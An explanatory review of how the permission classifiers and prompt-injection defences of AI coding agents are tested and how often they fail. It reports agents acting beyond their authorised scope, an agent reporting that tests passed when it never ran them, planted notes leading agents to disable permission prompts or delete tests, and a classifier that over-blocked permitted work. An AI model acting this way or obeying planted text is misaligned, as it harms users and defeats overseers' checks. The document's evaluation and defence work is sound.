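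Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed five commercial agents and found that they tended either to prompt users frequently or to rely on automatic review that users could barely see into or control. Both approaches leave out other points at which people can supervise an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and checking the results.

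Supervision can work well in some settings. Hossain and colleagues cite *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which participants did some web tasks alone and others while overseeing an agent. Overseeing the agent helped them avoid manipulative designs but also narrowed their attention.

Checking the results works less well if the user relies on the agent's summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions. The reports mentioned only about 9% of the actions, and in one, the agent claimed that all the tests had passed when it had never run them. A developer who reads only the agent's report on the test repair could easily miss a changed permission setting. The log of tool calls is a better place to look, but only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

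## Tests of automatic approval

A classifier that approves actions can make two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Neither rate means much alone, because a classifier could avoid every miss by blocking everything.

Even a low false-positive rate can be a nuisance, because most actions are harmless. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions and 10 are dangerous. A classifier that blocks 1% of the harmless actions stops the agent needlessly about 100 times, while blocking at most 10 dangerous actions. Users who get too many needless blocks may go back to bypass mode.

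### Anthropic's results by stage

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for auto mode on three sets of actions. It measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | False positives on real tool calls | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on synthetic data thefts |
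|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flags, so it can reduce needless blocks but can't catch what the first stage missed. It cut needless blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless calls. But it also released five or six of the 52 overeager actions and 39 of the 1,000 data thefts after the first stage had flagged them.

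Auto mode would be hard to use without this trade-off. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 blocks per session after about 235 tool calls with the quick check alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

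The 17% figure is about 9 misses in 52 cases, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The figure for data theft is more precise, with an interval of about 4.4% to 7.3%. The 6.6% for the quick check doesn't match a whole number of cases, since 3 misses in 52 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs.

These intervals account only for chance. People noticed all 52 actions, and actions that people overlook may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used this set to tune the quick check, so the results could be better than they would be on new cases.

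### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) is the first published independent test of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer system, restarting services and deleting stored files. Many are deliberately vague about which items the user means. An answer key lists the items the agent may change, based on their owner, ticket number and environment. Any action that affects something else counts as unsafe.

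The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (about 20%).

Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were file edits inside the workspace, which never reached the classifier. Of these edits, 51 were unsafe. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions among the 160 it did check, and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The file edits therefore explain only part of the high miss rate.

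The number of file edits also depends on how the researchers built the test. They simulated jobs and services with record files in the project folder, and the agent edited these files directly when it couldn't find the usual command. In most real projects, editing a local file would not cancel a job on another machine. But some teams manage live systems through project files, and in those projects a harmful edit could take effect before anyone reviewed it.

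One of the four types of task, deleting stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. In the other three types, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions, or 64%, which is still far above Anthropic's 17%.

### Whether the two results conflict

Anthropic and the team led by Ji defined dangerous actions differently. Each of Anthropic's 52 actions had struck someone as going too far during ordinary work. AmPermBench counts any departure from its answer key, even deleting one colleague's file in a development environment. Some of its requests say "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs", yet the answer key permits acting only on the user's own jobs, so a careful human assistant might also act on other people's by mistake.

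The tasks also differ. AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden items side by side, and a classifier that doesn't receive tool results has little information to tell them apart. Ji and colleagues therefore say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. This explanation fits Anthropic's study of paid testers, in which auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands.

A user's miss rate depends on the mix of dangerous actions in their work, which neither test measured. If a tenth of those actions resembled the AmPermBench actions that reached the classifier and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the overall rate would be about 22%. If the split were even, it would be about 44%.

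AmPermBench also compared auto mode with bypass mode, using the same model and requests. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode and 38 in bypass mode. It did noticeably better in auto mode at restarting services, but the same or slightly worse on the other three types of task.

### Rules the user never stated

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the AmPermBench requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on another coding agent, Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

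| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The table is a poor way to rank the products, because each checker reviewed its own agent's actions. The Codex result also comes from an unusual configuration, in which Auto-review had to approve commands inside the sandbox that it normally wouldn't review.

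Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%, and Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26%. All three also blocked fewer permitted actions.

Stating the rules helped the agents even more. When the researchers reran all the tasks with the rules included, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Much of the error that AmPermBench counts against the classifier therefore comes from information missing from the request. Users can't expect quite the same improvement, because the researchers took the rules from the answer key, and few people would write rules that complete.

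Some errors remained after the rules were clear. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it rated 30 actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, then approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were limited or reversible.

Yang and colleagues also show why a miss rate should be reported with a false-positive rate. When they switched Claude Code's classifier to a stronger model, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But the stronger model refused to answer every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

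Results can also change when a test is repeated. In three rounds with the same classifier model and the original requests, Claude Code missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. Its miss rate ranged from 42% to 67%, so small differences between products or versions mean little when each test runs only once.

### Apollo Research's exercise

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in auto mode. According to its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the company did this partly by inserting harmful behaviour of varying severity into records of real coding sessions. This tests whether the classifier blocks a harmful action, but not whether planted text could get an agent to attempt one.

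Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the project, such as whether the code was public. The classifier's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Apollo ran a second test on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, because a developer who has studied particular attacks can learn to block those and little else. On this set, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version also missed 12% of the held-out set, the revised version missed about 8%. The improvement seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic studied.

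The held-out attacks came from the same team and exercise, so they don't show how the classifier would perform against someone who studied the revised version and looked for new weaknesses. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. All the figures come from Anthropic, which doesn't give the number of attacks. Apollo's own account has no figures.

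Apollo also asked whether a classifier should block a risky change when the agent writes it or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early interrupts work that may never do harm, but waiting leaves fewer chances to stop a harmful change. Auto mode waits in most cases, because it exempts most workspace edits from the classifier's review. AmPermBench shows that this can let through edits that do damage by themselves.

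### Tests that involve planted instructions

Anthropic's 52 actions and AmPermBench both concern a well-meaning agent that goes too far. Anthropic's synthetic examples of data theft resemble what an attacker might want, but Anthropic generated the actions directly instead of planting text for an agent to read. None of these results measures how often automatic approval misses prompt injection.

Yang and colleagues included planted instructions in 244 cases per agent, taken from the AgentDojo benchmark. All the out-of-scope actions they recorded came from the ordinary maintenance requests, so the planted-instruction cases could measure only the checkers' false-positive rates, which were about 12% for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code. When a model resists an injection, the test doesn't show whether the classifier would have stopped the action if the model had attempted it.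 Trajectory Labs' evaluation for Anthropic has a similar limit, because it measured how often attacks succeeded against the model and its safeguards together.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the defence directly. At each step of a task, it offers the defence tool calls that the task doesn't need and records which ones the defence would allow, whether or not an agent proposed them. Each call is weighted by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The score is the total weight of the calls allowed divided by the total weight of those offered. A defence that blocked nine reversible reads but allowed one payment to a stranger would score 27/36, or 75%.

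In tests, five defences, including auto mode, differed widely in how much unneeded access they allowed. Attack success rates and task completion did not predict these differences. A defence may therefore have a low attack success rate because the model ignored the planted text, and it could do much worse with a model that is easier to mislead.

OpenAI tested Auto-review separately on injection. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer missed 0.7% of synthetic cases in which an injection led to running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When they also counted destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate was 14 times as high, at 9.8%. They say that most of the additional misses were not very serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

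Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. Claude Code missed 17%, but on different test cases, and OpenAI doesn't say how many it used. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which suggests it rarely blocks requests needlessly. Users approve nearly everything, though, so some of its refusals may have been correct.

These results don't include a miss rate for the attack in the test-repair example, where a planted note leads the agent to turn off its permission prompts. OpenAI's overeagerness cases include weakening security, but OpenAI doesn't report those cases separately from data transfers and irreversible actions. Anthropic's synthetic set covers only data theft.

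Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode on SABER, a benchmark whose harms include weakened security controls. Of the 682 tasks they used, 275 contain planted instructions, and the rest involve an agent's own mistakes or requests that are dangerous in context. Claude Code in auto mode caused harm in 14.8% of the tasks. That figure is a share of all tasks, including those in which the agent never attempted anything harmful, so it isn't the rate at which auto mode missed harmful actions. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product people use.

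In the second benchmark, a user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files. With auto mode on, 62.7% of these tasks still ended in harm. The request and the command both look normal, so a classifier that judges only those has little basis for blocking the command.

The same researchers built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated environment that it can restore, then gives a record of the effects to a model that approves or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, Caper undoes the changes. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper in Claude Code reduced the share of tasks in which harm occurred from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second benchmark and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. Caper blocked only 2% of otherwise identical commands that ran a harmless version of the tool.

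Caper's developers also created the second benchmark, so other tests may show a smaller advantage. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper, for example by making a program behave differently when it detects a test. Caper can't take back data that a command has already sent over the network, so it runs commands with network access disabled.

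## Controlled tests of agents that read planted instructions

In a controlled test, researchers plant instructions where an agent will read them and count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. This attack success rate measures the model and its protections together, whereas a classifier's miss rate covers only harmful actions the model has already attempted. Attack success rates published in 2026 range from zero to over 90%, largely because the tests used different attacks, harms and protections.

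### How researchers build a test

A test needs a legitimate task, some planted content, a harmful outcome that researchers can measure, and a check that the agent still does useful work. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) asked an agent to repair five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing set of tests. They also planted an instruction to do something the repair didn't require, either running a program in the project or writing to one of its files. Obeying the instruction left a marker on the disk that an ordinary repair would never produce.

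After each run, the researchers checked for the marker and whether the project's tests passed. They recorded the two results separately because an agent can fix the bug and obey the attacker in the same run. A marker on the disk is better evidence than the agent's report, which may leave out what it did. A good test also includes a run without the protection, to separate the protection's effect from the model's own resistance.

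The AgentDojo benchmark (2024) followed this pattern with simulated assistant tasks such as handling email and bank payments. OS-Harm (2025) tested agents that operate a desktop through its screen, and covered planted instructions, deliberate misuse and the agent's own mistakes. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so the original scores are mainly of historical interest.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

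In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation but didn't have access to the scenarios. A successful attack would have stolen sensitive data, committed financial fraud or phished for the user's credentials.

| Models and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% for each |
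| Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, without added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, correspond to 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts. The 0.09% average would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if it covers the same three Claude models.

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The zero is therefore weak evidence of how well auto mode would protect a model that is easier to mislead. The Codex results are more informative about its reviewer, because switching from full access to Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds.

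Trajectory Labs built its own browser connection and used it for both agents, so the evaluation didn't test the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

The testers developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so no model in the comparison faced attacks designed for it. This could have favoured either company. Attacks that fool one Claude model may work better on its successors than on an OpenAI model, but Anthropic also knew more about the older model's weaknesses when it trained the newer ones.

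Before the results came out, Anthropic's Cat Wu told an audience that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison, who quoted the remark, wanted more independent confirmation. Trajectory Labs is a separate company, but Anthropic paid for its evaluation.

### How much zero in 720 can rule out

An attack with a small chance of success can fail 720 times in a row. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of 720 failures is (1 − p)⁷²⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.42%. If the true rate were higher than that, more than 95% of such evaluations would include at least one success.

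But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If each scenario always ended the same way, the repeats would add no information, leaving only 72 independent results. Solving (1 − p)⁷² = 5% then gives an upper limit of about 4.1%, about ten times as high as the limit for 720 independent results.

Repeated runs of the same scenario do seem to be related. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a similar browser test, with 110 scenarios run ten times each. Without safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded, all in 10 scenarios. If the successes had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, they would have been spread across about 26. But the affected scenarios averaged about three successes in ten runs, so repeating them did add some information. A reasonable upper limit for the Trajectory Labs result is somewhere between 0.4% and 4%.

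Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested, because the 72 scenarios aren't a random sample of what attackers might try.

### Rehberger's attacks on auto mode

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks that succeeded in three or four of five runs against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* repeats Rehberger's warning that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%.

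This doesn't contradict the zero for the same model, because Trajectory Labs' scenarios didn't include Rehberger's attacks and measured data theft, fraud and phishing rather than code execution. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions planted by the attacker. The result for the user is still the same, because a stranger's code runs on their computer.

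In a few runs, Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Users therefore can't count on an agent to clean up after an attack, even when it recognises one.

According to Crosley, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as informative and did not treat it as a vulnerability to fix. The company described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said the real security boundary is operating-system isolation combined with egress control. Rehberger thought this reply didn't fit with Anthropic's publicity about a success rate of zero. Crosley thinks the two are compatible, but he also thinks Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product.

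Anthropic's reply is sound security advice. But that same month, the company had made auto mode the default for many users, who still had to turn on Claude Code's sandbox themselves.

In early September, Anthropic narrowed what auto mode approves by adding a rule against several ways of getting around containment, and a question before the agent first reads a file outside the workspace. Anthropic didn't say in the release notes whether either change would have stopped Rehberger's attacks.

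### Why fixed tests and adaptive attackers disagree

A fixed test uses a list of attacks written in advance, often against older models, so it measures how well a new model resists known attacks. An adaptive test, in which the attacker studies the result of each attempt and changes the next one, measures how hard it is to find an attack that works. A model can do very well on the fixed test and badly on the adaptive one because the fixed list doesn't include attacks tailored to that model's weaknesses.

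All the coding and benchmark attacks reported in Anthropic's September card came from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The fixed benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. It covers 37 scenarios in which agents write code, use other tools or operate a screen.

For the coding tests, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that improves through practice. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer Claude models. Anthropic ran these tests with and without the scanner that checks incoming content for planted instructions.

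| Attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 | Success rate without the scanner | Success rate with the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark, one attempt | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Fixed benchmark, at least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Earlier version of Shade, coding | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Stronger version of Shade, coding | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |

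The scanner reduced successful attempts by more than three-quarters against both versions of Shade. It had much less effect on the number of scenarios in which the stronger version eventually succeeded. The success rate per attempt matters more to someone whose agent reads one planted note, while the number of scenarios matters more to a company that faces a persistent attacker.

The earlier version's results also show why the formula for repeated attempts can mislead. If every attempt had a 2.05% chance of success, 200 independent attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 39 of the 40 scenarios. Shade succeeded in only 18, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others.

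Anthropic calls the stronger test "highly permissive" because Shade had practised on the same scenarios it was tested on. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will notice. These are good reasons not to treat 12.80% as an everyday risk. But attackers can practise on their own copy of a popular agent, where no victim would see the failed attempts. Shade also ran unchanged against Claude Fable 5.1, so an attacker who adapted to that model could do better.

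Changing the attacker can also reverse a comparison between models. Without the scanner, and with both models using extended reasoning, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Claude Opus 5. The stronger version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5.

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 fooled an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier blocks some requests to Fable 5.1 and passes them to Opus 4.8, which answered about 95% of requests in the earlier Shade test and 64% in the stronger one. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests in the earlier test and 2,826 in the stronger one, and no attack succeeded on any of them. This result is encouraging, but the two models may not have faced equally difficult attacks, because the classifier decided which requests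 each one received. Users also get the same combination that Anthropic tested, so the overall attack success rate is the relevant one for them.

Earlier results from Anthropic show that a good score can quickly become outdated. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a coding environment. When the model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% after 200 attempts. By September, the pattern had reversed. Shade succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 in screen-based tasks, while a stronger version of Shade succeeded far more often in coding. The coding environment had looked safe partly because nobody had yet built an effective attacker for it.

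Anthropic also reported in May that, in another Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

### Results for OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in the company's own test, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such figures measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

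The attacks in this test came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. Training against one attacker might teach a model to resist that attacker's methods more than prompt injection in general. Gray Swan's benchmark gives some support to this concern, because it showed roughly a threefold improvement, compared with eighteenfold in OpenAI's test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Some of the difference between the tests may come from counting 15 attempts together, but Astra was considerably harder to mislead than its predecessor in both.

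Anthropic's card lists a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash on the same benchmark. This was the best result for a model from another company, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%.

These numbers allow only a rough comparison because the tests differed. OpenAI's version contained 1,810 attacks instead of 1,804. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled and the Claude models without their injection scanner, though Anthropic's other blocking classifiers were on. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the recent competitions, because attacks tailored to those models would have made them look worse.

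In another test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where messages encouraged them to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. Astra's result is still good evidence of improvement, because the same messages worked so often on the earlier model.

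### CapScope: different permissions for each agent

Bouras and colleagues built their test to evaluate CapScope, a permission system that applies the idea of capabilities to coding agents. CapScope doesn't try to recognise planted instructions. It limits what each agent can do after reading them, in three steps:

1. Before any agent reads the project's contents, a separate model receives the user's request and a list of file names. It predicts which permissions the job will need, and ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as an upper limit.
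2. When the main agent gives part of the job to a subagent, the harness gives the subagent its own permissions within that limit.
3. The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

In CapScope, a capability combines a type of effect (reading files, writing files or running commands) with a rule that accepts or rejects the details of a tool call, such as a file's location. The harness allows a call only if the agent has a capability whose effect type matches the call's and whose rule accepts its details. The capabilities are stored outside the prompt, so planted text can't add to them.

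Suppose one subagent runs a project's tests and another edits its source code to fix bugs. If the test output contains an instruction to change a source file, the first subagent may try to obey, but it doesn't have permission to edit the file. A single set of permissions for the whole task couldn't block that edit, because fixing the bugs requires permission to edit source code.

The researchers compared CapScope with three other arrangements. They planted instructions in five places: the project's description, a file of standing instructions for agents, a skill file, a comment in the source code and the output of the tests. They ran each combination of arrangement and place three times on each of five repair tasks, for a total of 300 runs, or 75 per arrangement.

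| Permission system | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Completed repairs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Permissions for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the planted instructions called for actions that would be normal in another repair. Limiting permissions to the task helped somewhat, and giving each agent only its own share of those permissions helped much more.

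Bouras and colleagues also found that, with CapScope on, the model attempted the planted action in 34 runs and the harness allowed it in 3. The improvement therefore came from the permission check, not from the model ignoring the planted text. The Trajectory Labs result is almost the opposite, because the models rarely followed the attacks and there was little left for the classifier to stop.

All three successful attacks came through the file of standing instructions. Some permissions were broader than the subtask needed, and planted text could also influence how the main agent divided the work and therefore which permissions it requested. CapScope can't correct a permission it has already granted.

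The restricted agent completed four fewer repairs than the unrestricted agent. Of its seven failures, two came from permissions that were too narrow, and two occurred because the subagent that found the repair couldn't write it and the job wasn't passed to one that could. In the other three, the agent fixed the code but ran out of time before finishing. Runs also took more than twice as long on average, partly because the model often kept retrying actions the harness had blocked. Having a person available to approve missing permissions or end a run might reduce some of these failures and delays.

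The test was small and used one model, Qwen3.5 Flash, on simple Python bugs. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the three successes don't show how well CapScope would resist an attacker who had studied it. Permission to run tests also lets an agent run other code in the project, so the researchers recommend adding a sandbox.

### More capable models that follow more instructions

*RepoGuardBench* tests agents that run entirely on the user's hardware, using models that anyone can download. It has 94 repair tasks, with instructions planted in places such as project descriptions, bug reports, comments and test logs. The main experiment had 2,340 runs with eight simple defences and four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of models.

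The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), never attempted the planted action. The rate of attempts rose to 22% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 58% for 7 billion and 83% for 14 billion. The smallest model probably scored zero because of limited ability more than caution, since a model that struggles to follow instructions will also struggle to follow an attacker's. Tests should therefore report completed repairs alongside attack success rates.

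Despite the trend, the largest current models aren't necessarily the most vulnerable. Anthropic and OpenAI train theirs specifically to resist injection, and Astra did much better than its less capable predecessor. But a larger model may not be safer than the small local model it replaces.

With a strict sandbox, the attacks still succeeded 2.1% of the time, mostly when an instruction file led the agent to delete tests. The sandbox checked where the agent made changes but couldn't determine whether deleting the tests made sense. A developer might then see the remaining tests pass without realising that some were missing.

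Commercial agents can also fail to stop an attack when the attacker's text resembles their task. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, summarises an experiment by Singh, Yang and Chen that gave three commercial coding agents malicious bug reports to work on. In 4,176 runs, 66.5% of the reports got past every protection, and all the blocks came from the models rather than the software around them.

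A stranger's bug report is a particularly difficult case because the user has asked the agent to act on it, so the agent has to work out which of the report's instructions are needed to fix the bug.

### Which harms the tests measure

A low rate of data theft doesn't necessarily mean a low rate of code execution. Sending a user's passwords to an outside address isn't part of a normal repair, which gives both the model and a classifier a clear basis for refusing. But almost every repair involves running a program, and a harmful program may look much like the project's own tests.

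| Test | What counted as a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Data theft, financial fraud or phishing for credentials |
| Gray Swan's fixed benchmark | Data theft, data destruction, system compromise or unauthorised payments |
| Bouras and colleagues | Running an unneeded program or changing an unrelated file in the project |
| *RepoGuardBench* | Harmless imitations of attacks, including the deletion of tests |

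The Trajectory Labs result is therefore strong evidence about a particular set of thefts and frauds, but only indirect evidence about code execution. Gray Swan's benchmark is broader, and the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 in the benchmark's coding scenarios was 0.3% within 15 attempts. That rate combines several kinds of harm, so it doesn't show how often an attacker managed to run code. The CapScope experiment tested code execution more directly, because some of its planted instructions were to run a program, but that program was already in the project and was harmless.

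Weakened protections get even less attention. OpenAI counted how often its models weakened security during simulated office work. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 8.1% of the relevant tests, or 1.9% when it was told when to ask the user for confirmation, and Astra never did. But those tests relied on ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, and OpenAI doesn't describe any planted instructions in them.

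Researchers could test the note in the test-repair example with the method that Bouras and colleagues used. They would plant a note containing an instruction to turn off the agent's permission prompts, then compare the settings file before and after the repair. Recording both attempted and completed changes would show whether the model ignored the note or the harness blocked the change.
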